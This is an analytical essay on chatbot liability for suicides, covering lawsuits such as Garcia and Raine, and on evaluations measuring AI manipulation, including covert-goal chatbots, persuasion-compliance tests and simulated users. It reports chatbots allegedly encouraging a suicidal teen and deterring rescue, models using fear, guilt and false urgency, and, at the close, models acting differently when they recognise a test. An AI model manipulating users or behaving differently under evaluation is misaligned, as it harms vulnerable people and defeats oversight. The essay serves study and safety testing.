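The trial judge found that Roy had begun an attempt and then abandoned it of his own accord. Carter, who was on the phone, told him to go back and did nothing to get help as he died. The judge treated this conduct, rather than the long series of messages before it, as the cause of death. The highest court accepted that she had overpowered his will when she told him to go back, so his own act did not break the chain of causation. It also held that the First Amendment does not protect words that are themselves the means of committing such a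 crime.

Roy's change of mind gave the court unusually good evidence about what he would have done without Carter's encouragement. He had stopped, Carter told him to continue, and he did. A change like this during a conversation can raise the probability of necessity well above what group statistics support. It isn't conclusive, since people who abandon an attempt sometimes resume it without encouragement. The call was also less well documented than a logged chatbot conversation would be. Nobody recorded it, and the court relied on Carter's description of it to a friend about two months later.

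Carter's case is a less useful guide to whether a company is guilty. Carter knew what was happening and chose her words in response. A company makes most of its decisions before a conversation starts, when it trains the model, writes the model's instructions and decides what should trigger an alarm.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company runs Character.AI, an app in which users talk to chatbots that play characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised her allegations and, as the rules require, assumed they were true.

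According to the complaint, Setzer started using the app in April 2023 and was addicted within a couple of months. He became withdrawn, left his school basketball team and did worse in class. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and exchanged messages with a character he believed he loved, who urged him to come home to her. Moments afterwards he injured himself, and he died about an hour later.

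The timing supports his mother's case more than timing usually does because, according to the complaint, his decline came after he began using the app. The messages are harder to interpret. Setzer had earlier told the same character that he would keep living and try to get back to her. The company could cite this as evidence that the character gave him a reason to live, while his mother could argue that his life had come to depend on a fiction, which made the later invitation to come home dangerous.

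In May 2025 the court allowed most of the claims to continue. It declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, because the companies had not explained why words assembled by a language model count as expression. It rejected the argument that Character Technologies had the kind of control over Setzer that a hospital has over a patient. But it still found a duty, because the companies had allegedly released a product that created a foreseeable risk they could control.

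The court also accepted that the app could be a product, so its manufacturer could be liable for defects without having been careless. The court treated the app as a product only for claims about its defects, such as the lack of an age check, and not for claims about the ideas it expressed. It reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". This means the conversations would not have happened but for the alleged defects, but it leaves open whether Setzer would have died without the conversations. The court did not rule separately on whether his suicide broke the chain of causation.

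No jury will decide these questions in Garcia's case, because the companies settled in January 2026 (Axios, *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, 2026). A settlement can reflect the cost of a trial or fear of bad publicity as well as the strength of the evidence. When the ruling came out, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The warning is fair, since proving the allegations is much harder than stating them.

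### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents' amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges a chain of events leading from OpenAI's decisions to his death.

The chain begins in May 2024, when OpenAI allegedly stopped instructing ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm and instead instructed it to let users feel heard and not to change the subject or end the conversation. Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork that September and was confiding in it about his anxiety by late autumn. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide from its list of prohibited content. According to the complaint, over the next two months ChatGPT gave him information about methods, received photographs of his injuries, and continued the conversation. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for his family so that somebody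 would try to stop him, it urged him not to. Five days before his death, it offered to draft a farewell note.

Of these allegations, the one about the sign is the most relevant to causation, because Raine was considering something that might have saved him. His parents would still have to show that he would otherwise have left the sign, and that somebody would have seen it in time to help.

The complaint also claims that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, after the rules changed in February, and that messages about self-harm increased tenfold. The rule change may have led him to chat more, but worsening distress could also explain the increase. OpenAI could test the first explanation by checking whether use rose among similar users at the same time.

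OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death (Insurance Journal, 2025). Its lawyers wrote that Raine told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* reports that the company also argued he had misused the service and broken its terms, and that it gave the court complete transcripts under seal. The public has therefore seen only the passages each side selected.

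The earlier risk factors matter, but they don't settle the but-for question. Suppose that, among teenagers with the same history, 2 in 1,000 would die within a few months if the chatbot responded well and 6 in 1,000 if it responded as the complaint alleges. At least two thirds of the deaths in the second group would then be due to the chatbot's responses. If the figures were 5 and 6 in 1,000, that minimum would be only a sixth. OpenAI needs evidence that the history would probably have led to his death at about that time anyway, and his parents need evidence that it would not. Nobody has published figures that would show either.

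The 100 referrals can also help either side. They suggest that another crisis-line referral would have achieved little, which weakens any claim that ChatGPT should have made more. But they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger, which makes the harm easier to foresee and strengthens the claim that it should have ended the conversations or alerted someone. Google gave a similar response to a suit over its Gemini chatbot, saying that it referred the user to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

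### The cases still waiting

As of the start of December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families who were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. One judge is handling 33 of the suits together, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, the families would probably have to prove that OpenAI was careless. In July, lawyers told the court to expect at least 50 suits, and *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the litigation could last for years.

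One of the suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. After his death, the family found a line about "the flourishing mind" on the back of one of his paintings. If ChatGPT used the phrase first, the match suggests that he took it from the conversations, but it does not show that he would have lived if he had never come across the idea.

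Public authorities may not have to prove what any individual would have done otherwise. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over a range of alleged violations, many of them similar to claims that Meta had recently settled. A state suing under a consumer-protection law can often win by showing that a company misled the public, whether or not the deception led to a death, so a win would be weak evidence about what caused any particular death.

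### A safer chatbot, not no chatbot

To decide whether a defective design caused an act, a court has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the same person had used a safer version of the product. Comparing what happened with a world without chatbots can give a very different answer.

| | Deaths per 1,000 people in crisis: no chatbot | Safer version | Actual version |
|---|---|---|---|
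| Product A | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Product B | 4 | 9 | 10 |

Product A causes no more deaths overall than having no chatbot. But the safer version would have prevented 6 of the 10 deaths, so if nothing else distinguishes the cases, the defect more likely than not caused any one of them. Product B is much more dangerous than no chatbot, but the proposed change would have prevented only one death in ten. A family could show that product B probably caused a death and still lose a claim based on that defect.

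In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer can be liable for injuries that a reasonably safe car would have prevented in a crash, even though car manufacturers argued that they do not cause crashes. The makers of product A might similarly object that the law is punishing them for failing to save lives. But by the court's reasoning, a company that knows distressed people will use its chatbot may have to design for them.

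Each alleged defect also calls for a different safer version.

| Alleged defect | What the court has to imagine | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| No age check (*Garcia*) | The boy could not use the app | He could have lied about his age or used a rival |
| No warning (*Garcia*) | His mother would have kept him off the app and sought more help | He found his phone after his parents took it away |
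| Human mannerisms (*Garcia*) | A chatbot that was plainly a machine | He might have become just as attached to it |
| No refusal to discuss self-harm (*Raine*) | A chatbot that declined or ended the chat | He could have reworded his questions or looked elsewhere |

The claim about warnings depends on the parent's behaviour instead of the child's. Under Florida law, a parent who already knew the risks, or who ignored a warning label, could not blame the harm on a missing warning. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and the court did not require her to show that she had a history of obeying warnings. Her allegation is plausible, but she made this prediction about her own behaviour after her son's death.

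Raine's parents have an unusually concrete alternative design to point to, because they allege that OpenAI itself used the stricter rule until May 2024. They also allege that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted books, so it was able to refuse. If true, these allegations show that a different design was possible, but not that it would have saved their son. OpenAI could argue that a flat refusal leaves a desperate person with nobody to talk to, and that its newer instruction was meant to avoid this. Both predictions are guesses without evidence about how people in crisis respond to each design.

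Experiments could provide the missing evidence. A company could give a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and measure whether fewer of them later needed emergency treatment than users who didn't yet have it. The result would not prove what happened to one teenager, but it would be much better evidence than lawyers' intuitions.

### Encouraging and failing to prevent

A court judges whether encouragement caused an act by imagining the conversation without the encouraging words. Judging whether a failure to prevent the act was a cause usually involves more uncertain steps, because the court has to imagine adding something, such as an alert to a parent, and then work out how other people would have responded.

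Families of people killed or injured in the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI, partly on the claim that it was negligent because it flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Suppose that, after a report, the police would have had a 70% chance of acting in time, and that timely action would have had a 60% chance of preventing the attack. The chance that a report would have prevented the attack is then 42%, which is below the civil threshold even though each step was more likely than not. Jurors who consider the steps one at a time may miss that the combined chance is too low.

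The law also imposes fewer duties to rescue people than to avoid harming them. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. OpenAI can argue that the maker of a general-purpose chatbot has even less of a duty than a pastor. Some plaintiffs are trying to avoid this argument by comparing chatbots to doctors. One suit over a death alleges that OpenAI practised medicine without authorisation, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026).

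Families can argue that a company that builds the system, reads the danger signs and continues the conversation is not a bystander, and they can ask the court to make the company prove that acting would have been useless. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its failings had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. This argument is weaker for chatbots because the company usually has a full record of the conversation, but it is stronger when the question is what would have happened after an alert, which nobody can know because the company never sent one.

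The companies' most practical objection is that there would be too many false alarms. At the rate Anthropic found in its analysis of Claude, more than 300,000 of a service's 100 million daily conversations would show signs of severe vulnerability. Most of the users in those conversations are in no immediate danger, and some would stop confiding in a chatbot that might call the police. The objection is weaker when a company's staff have already examined a particular account and found it alarming.

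Many suits combine the two kinds of claim. Raine's parents allege both that ChatGPT discouraged their son from seeking rescue and that it failed to end the conversations. If the first allegation is true, the second matters less, because removing the chatbot's words might have been enough for somebody else to help him.

### Why undue influence fits poorly

Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can cancel a gift, contract or will if someone used excessive persuasion to overcome the giver's free will. A typical case involves a carer who isolates an elderly man and persuades him to leave her his house. Judges look at how vulnerable he was, how much authority she had over him, what tactics she used and whether the result was unfair.

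The doctrine of undue influence seems to fit some chatbot conversations well. Lawsuits allege that vulnerable users came to trust a chatbot as an adviser, and that it flattered them and isolated them from their families. In some states, the doctrine also eases the problem of not knowing what the person would have done without the influence. If a trusted person helped to arrange a transaction and gained too much from it, the court may presume undue influence and require that person to disprove it.

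But the remedy is to undo a transaction, and a court cannot undo a death. The presumption also depends on who gained. Unlike the carer who gets a house, a chatbot company gains nothing from a user's death and loses a customer. Plaintiffs could reply that the company gained from the months of heavy use beforehand, but that would only be a reason to cancel the subscription and wouldn't prove that the company sought the death. The doctrine would fit better if a chatbot persuaded a lonely user to spend thousands of pounds on its premium features.

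### The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube

In a related case about social media, a Los Angeles jury on 25 March 2026 found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said that features such as endless scrolling made her use the apps compulsively, and that this contributed to depression, anxiety about her body and suicidal thoughts.

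The jurors had to decide whether Meta and YouTube had each been negligent and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing the plaintiff's harm. They did not have to find that social media was the only cause or the main one. They also had to ignore the content of the posts and videos she had seen, because American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. They awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%, and another $3 million in punitive damages.

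The jurors heard from K.G.M., experts on addiction, a former therapist, and executives including Meta's chief, Mark Zuckerberg. They also saw internal company documents about young users. The companies argued that her problems had other origins, including her difficult family life. The documents were evidence of what the companies knew and intended, which is relevant to negligence and foreseeability, but not of how she would have fared on an Instagram without endless scrolling. To judge that, the jurors had to rely on her history and the opinions of people who had treated or studied patients like her.

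The verdict shows that a jury can accept a causal claim about design without a precise estimate of the effect on one person. It does not bind the judges in the chatbot cases, and it is only indirect evidence of how juries in those cases will decide. K.G.M. was alive, so the jury did not have to consider whether a suicide broke the chain of causation. She could also describe her own experience, while the family of someone who has died must rely on records and other people's memories.

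Chatbots also make it harder to separate design from content. Jurors can consider endless scrolling without asking what each video showed, but a chatbot's design reaches the user almost entirely through the words it writes. The Florida court allowed product claims about the app and excluded claims about ideas expressed within it, but it did not have to decide whether an encouraging reply is part of the app or an idea expressed within it. If a future court excludes the replies, the family will lose much of its best evidence about cause. If the court admits them, the jury can read what the chatbot wrote just before the person acted, which K.G.M.'s jury could not do with the posts she saw.

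## Tests of AI models for manipulation

A transcript can show a jury that a chatbot invented a deadline or played on someone's guilt, but not whether this changed what the person did. Before releasing a model, some AI developers now count how often it uses manipulative tactics and run experiments to see whether people who talk to it change their minds or part with money.

### Propensity and efficacy

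*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how far a conversation with it changes people's beliefs or actions. It links propensity to process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to get around a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. It links efficacy to outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

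Suppose a chatbot tells a father that he is failing his children unless he buys a supplement today, and he ends the chat without buying it. The attempt to manipulate him is a process harm, but it led to no outcome harm. If another chatbot describes the supplement accurately, and he buys it and it makes him feel unwell, the outcome is bad even though nobody manipulated him.

Researchers can measure propensity from the text of conversations alone. Efficacy depends on what people would have believed or done without the model's influence, so measuring it requires participants and a comparison group. Neither measurement captures outcome harm directly, because researchers cannot ethically persuade participants to do something that seriously hurts them.

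### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). In each experiment, they randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

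- a chatbot with a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics
- a chatbot with a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, which the researchers told not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation
- no chatbot, only a set of cards with short arguments that favoured one side

The chats lasted at least five exchanges. In the policy experiments, topics included live facial recognition for British participants and replacing farm subsidies with cash for Indian participants. Participants could then agree to sign a petition and give a campaign group some of their bonus, which was £3 in Britain. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary £1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could ask to see a professional adviser and stake a small extra bonus on their plan.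 In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower, gentler one. They could ask to consult a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

Participants stated their position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after using the chatbot or cards. If they started neutral or on the side that the chatbot or cards favoured, their belief counted as strengthened when they moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. If they started on the other side, their belief counted as reversed when they crossed the midpoint.

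The researchers report odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 316 people strengthened their belief after talking to the manipulative chatbot and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. After the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76. The relative risk is smaller, at 2.9 (49% ÷ 17%). The two measures usually differ this much when an outcome is common.

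| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio, covert goal only (95% interval) | Odds ratio, told to manipulate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: belief reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: agreed to sign | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
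| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Finance: belief reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
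| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Health: belief reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

In policy and finance, both chatbots changed more beliefs than the cards did. The chatbots had smaller effects on actions, which fits the gap between opinions and actions in the petition experiments. They raised agreement to sign by 5 to 7 points and investment of the bonus by 8 to 10 points, but had no detectable effect on donations or on requests for a financial adviser.

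These figures also set a lower limit on the probability of necessity. Sampling error aside, at least one in six of the people who agreed to sign after talking to the manipulative chatbot would not have agreed if they had read the cards instead (40% agreed after the chatbot, 34% after the cards).

The results in health were weaker. The manipulative chatbot reversed more beliefs than the cards but was no better at strengthening them, and it did not detectably change what people did. The chatbot with only a covert goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards.

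### What the cards do to the results

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, describes health as the subject on which the AI was least effective. But a larger share of eligible participants strengthened their beliefs after talking to the manipulative chatbot about health (59%) than about finance (49%). Finance has the much larger odds ratio because only 17% strengthened their beliefs after reading the finance cards, compared with 58% after reading the health cards.

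The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group and the finance cards as the views of analysts, and people may find other customers more convincing. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that strong cards could explain part of the difference between topics. But the health chatbot also seems to have performed worse. Participants rated the version with only a covert goal 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. The researchers suggest that safety training on medical topics may have made the health chatbot repeat the information it was given.

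Because the policy cards were one-sided, the odds ratios measure a chatbot's effect beyond that of one-sided text. None of the nine experiments had a group that read balanced information or nothing at all, so it is unknown how many of the 31% of eligible participants who changed sides after reading the cards would have done so anyway. The slant probably also makes the chatbots look weaker than a neutral comparison would. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which used a neutral chat for comparison, found larger effects on signing, but their petitions and procedures were different, so the cards may account for only part of the gap.

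Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it also counts honest persuasion. Isolating the effect of the instruction to manipulate requires comparing the two chatbots. They differed significantly on only 3 of the 12 outcomes: strengthened belief in finance, and both measures of belief in health. In policy and finance, the chatbot had most of its advantage over the cards even when it was not instructed to manipulate.

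The researchers invented the charities, funds and supplements for the study, barred participants from leaving the browser window to look them up, and told everyone the truth afterwards. Using invented options kept participants from real harm and ensured that nobody was already loyal to one of the funds. But participants could not check a claim or ask a friend, two ordinary defences against manipulation. People outside the laboratory may therefore be harder to manipulate, or easier if they have trusted a chatbot for months.

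The actions in finance and health are hard to interpret for another reason. The petition outcome counts only signatures for the side the chatbot argued for, but in finance people staked their bonus on whatever plan they had chosen. Someone who rejected the chatbot's advice and invested in the other fund would apparently count as a success for the chatbot. The rise from 52% to 62% is therefore good evidence that the conversation made people more willing to invest, but weak evidence that it influenced where they invested. Asking for a professional adviser is even harder to interpret as a sign of manipulation, since a careful person might do it because they distrusted the chatbot.

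### India, Britain and America

Outcomes differed by country in all three subjects. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed significantly from each other in only 5 of 12, according to the appendix. Indian participants were more likely to take the actions in health and policy, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs.

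These comparisons do not show that the chatbot was more manipulative, or more effective, in India. Akbulut and colleagues pooled the conditions within each country, so the rates include people who saw only the cards. If Indian participants were more willing to donate regardless of what they read, the rates would differ between India and Britain even if the chatbot had the same effect in both. Most of the policies discussed also differed between the two countries. The results are a good reason to repeat such tests in each country. To measure how the chatbot's effect varies, however, researchers would need to compare the chatbot with the cards within each country, then compare those differences across countries.

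### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

To measure propensity, the researchers had another AI model read every chatbot reply in the policy experiments. It looked for eight tactics, which Akbulut and colleagues call cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- turning people against an "other" group ("othering and maligning")
- creating doubt about the person's surroundings, such as the news media
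- creating doubt about the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one manipulative cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot given only a covert goal. The most common cues were fear, othering and guilt. A rate per reply understates how many people encounter a cue. If cues fell at random, a five-reply conversation would contain at least one 84% of the time with the first chatbot and 37% of the time with the second. The true shares are probably lower, since cues are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

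The AI judge's labels matched those of experts on 95% of clear examples. They matched human labels on only 57% of a harder set, which the researchers drew from replies flagged by an earlier version of the judge. Experts and laypeople also disagreed about the hard cases. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but borderline cases cannot easily explain such a wide gap between the two chatbots.

One chatbot used more than three times as many manipulative cues as the other but did not get clearly better results. In the policy domain, the two chatbots did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative tactics does not consistently predict their success, and that tests should measure frequency and success separately.

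The recommendation is sound, but the evidence for it comes only from the policy experiments, because the researchers didn't count cues in the others. The significant differences between the chatbots in finance and health therefore neither support nor contradict the conclusion. Even in policy, the manipulative chatbot did slightly better on all four outcomes. It reversed 49% of opposing beliefs, compared with 46% for the other chatbot, and the data are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 2 percentage points to an advantage of about 10. The experiments show that tripling the cues does not come close to tripling the effect, but they could easily have missed a modest effect.

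People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned a group or created doubt about their surroundings. No tactic had a significant association with what people did.

The researchers did not randomise individual tactics, so their results do not establish that frightening people backfires. If the chatbot tends to use fear when someone resists, fear will be correlated with unchanged beliefs even if it works a little.

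Researchers can script manipulative tactics in advance so that every participant meets the same ones, whatever they write. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant sees 28 chatbot messages, 10 of which contain scripted tactics. The researchers record whether participants notice a tactic and, separately, how often they choose the option it favours. To tell whether the tactics affected those choices, the researchers would still need a comparison, which they could get by randomising which decisions come with a tactic and which with a neutral message.

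### Testing whether a model will try

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which tests whether a chatbot will try to persuade people, because researchers cannot ethically test whether it can talk them into something like joining a terrorist group. The evaluation, by the research organisation FAR.AI, covers 600 topics, from harmless opinions and facts to conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as violence.

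In a test by Kowal and colleagues, one AI model is told to persuade a second, which plays a person who strongly disagrees with a statement. A third model reads each of the persuader's messages and decides whether it is an attempt to shape the person's beliefs or actions. The test counts attempts whether or not they succeed. Kowal and colleagues argue that a message that fails with one person may work on someone more vulnerable, and that persuasion that takes so little effort could reach enormous numbers of people.

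They found that many models that always refuse to help with a harmful act when asked directly would still try to persuade someone else to commit it. In the tests from August 2025, even the most cautious of four leading models did so in about a quarter of cases. Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026). On the plainly harmful topics, the rate of attempts had fallen to nearly zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35%.

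A model's rate depends heavily on how the researchers run it. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75% when they removed two sentences from the instruction, one describing a research study and the other urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Its rate fell from about 90% to about 25% when they set the model to reason for longer before answering. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every reasoning setting, so their results are more reliable.

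APE is a good test of whether a model obeys a harmful order, which matters for misuse because a model that always refuses cannot persuade anybody on the topic. It does not estimate how many people would be persuaded. It also differs from a test of manipulation because it counts honest arguments as attempts, and because the researchers order the model to persuade. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the model does when an ordinary user asks for advice.

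### Simulated users

Other tests use an AI model in place of the person and try to measure influence as well as attempts to manipulate. For *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios, mostly with the help of an AI model, in which a user asks for advice about matters such as a purchase, a career or a civic issue. They tested 13 models in four-turn conversations, with a separate model, GPT-4o, playing the user. Another version of GPT-4o scored each conversation for 15 manipulative tactics and rated how well the user had kept their independent judgement.

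Across 65 average scores, one for each model in each of five kinds of scenario, manipulation and resistance had a correlation of −0.89. Yue and colleagues interpret this as evidence that stronger manipulation has more impact on the user. The study's design largely builds in this correlation. The simulated user's instructions gave it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the chatbot targeted its weaknesses, and the chatbot's instructions listed those weaknesses and set a hidden goal. A single judge scored both sides of the same conversation, so a transcript that seemed sinister could get a high score for manipulation and a low one for resistance.

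The judge also scored manipulation generously. The researchers told it to count a single unnecessary sentence of empathy as manipulation if the model's private reasoning showed a purpose behind it. After they put all the scores on a common scale, the judge's scores correlated with human annotators' scores at 0.46. This is clearly better than chance, but the two sets of scores share only about a fifth of their variation.

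One CogManip finding from simulated users conflicts with results from real people. In CogManip, "emotional blackmail", which includes hinting at catastrophe to amplify fear, was the tactic most closely linked to lost resistance (correlation −0.81). In Google DeepMind's policy experiments with real people, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. Neither result is causal, and the two teams defined the tactics differently. Still, anyone who relied on the simulated users to decide which tactics to worry about would rank emotional blackmail near the top, even though appeals to fear and guilt had no such link with success among real people.

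CogManip is more useful for comparing models and instructions. Yue and colleagues varied the hidden instructions, so they can attribute the resulting changes in behaviour to those instructions. When they told the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 to prioritise objectivity and the user's autonomy, its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points on a ten-point scale. When they told it to push for a particular outcome, the score rose by 0.70. Similar changes to the instructions for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 hardly affected the simulated user's resistance.

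Akbulut and colleagues provide a rare direct check on simulated users, because they also generated synthetic conversations about public policy.

| Chatbot's instructions | Replies with a cue, real people | Replies with a cue, simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Covert goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the user decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

The simulated conversations contained more than twice as many cues as those with real participants. The researchers think real and simulated participants behave differently, and they had told some simulated users to challenge the chatbot's suggestions. They could also give the chatbot more adversarial instructions when no real person would read its replies, so differences between the users may not explain the whole gap. In both settings, though, the manipulative chatbot used about three times as many cues as the one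 with only a covert goal. Tests with simulated users may therefore be good enough to show which of two versions manipulates more, even if they overstate how often a person would receive a manipulative reply.

The last row of the table is the closest the study came to testing an ordinary assistant. Real participants talked only to chatbots with covert goals, so the experiments do not show how often a chatbot without one manipulates people or whether it affects them.

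### What developers report at release

Developers usually publish the results of safety tests in a document called a system card or model card, sometimes with a longer report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the first results for the model that Akbulut and colleagues later studied in more depth. It covers both propensity and efficacy, and the efficacy test had 610 British participants. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two models did not differ significantly in efficacy. Google DeepMind judged risk mainly by efficacy and concluded that the model was below its threshold.

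Kowal and colleagues object that the test was too small to support this reassurance. They point out that the odds of changing sides more than doubled from the older model to the newer one, and that the error bars covered almost the whole chart. They think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive as well as more willing.

They are right about the size of the test. Even if all 421 people in the manipulative condition had talked to each model, only about half would have started on the opposite side and been able to change. Comparing two groups of 210 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 14 percentage points or more. But with data this noisy, a doubling could also appear by chance, so the result is weak support for their explanation too. The later study of 10,101 people did not settle the matter because it did not include the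 older model.

The same report says outside testers tried about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. FAR.AI found almost total compliance on its plainly harmful topics. Both results can be correct because each rate describes only how the model responded to one set of prompts.

Anthropic tests a different ability, whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself, and reports the results in its cards. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, describes a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents. Anthropic uses a version of the model without the usual safeguards to measure the worst it could do. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that this version was well below the level needed to run such a campaign and that the finished model refused to run one.

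Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the version without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. The test seemed saturated, meaning that models score too high on it to be told apart, and the targets were simulated.

That is a fair description of the evidence, but the two reasons cast more doubt on a high score than on a low one. If simulated targets are easier to influence than people, a model that fails to influence them would probably fail with people too, but one that succeeds might still fail with people. A developer can therefore take some reassurance from such a test while its models score low, but it needs a test with human participants once they start to influence the simulated targets.

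OpenAI has also used simulated targets. Kowal and colleagues describe two of its tests, in which one model tries to get another to donate money or say a particular word. Success shows that a model can pursue a goal through conversation, but it measures influence on people only if a language model gives away imaginary money for the same reasons that a person gives away real money.

### Models that recognise a test

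A test of propensity is informative only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose a model uses manipulative tactics in 10% of its ordinary replies but in only 2% of its replies when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test conversations, the test will produce a rate of 3.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%), about a third of the true figure. Testing more conversations would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

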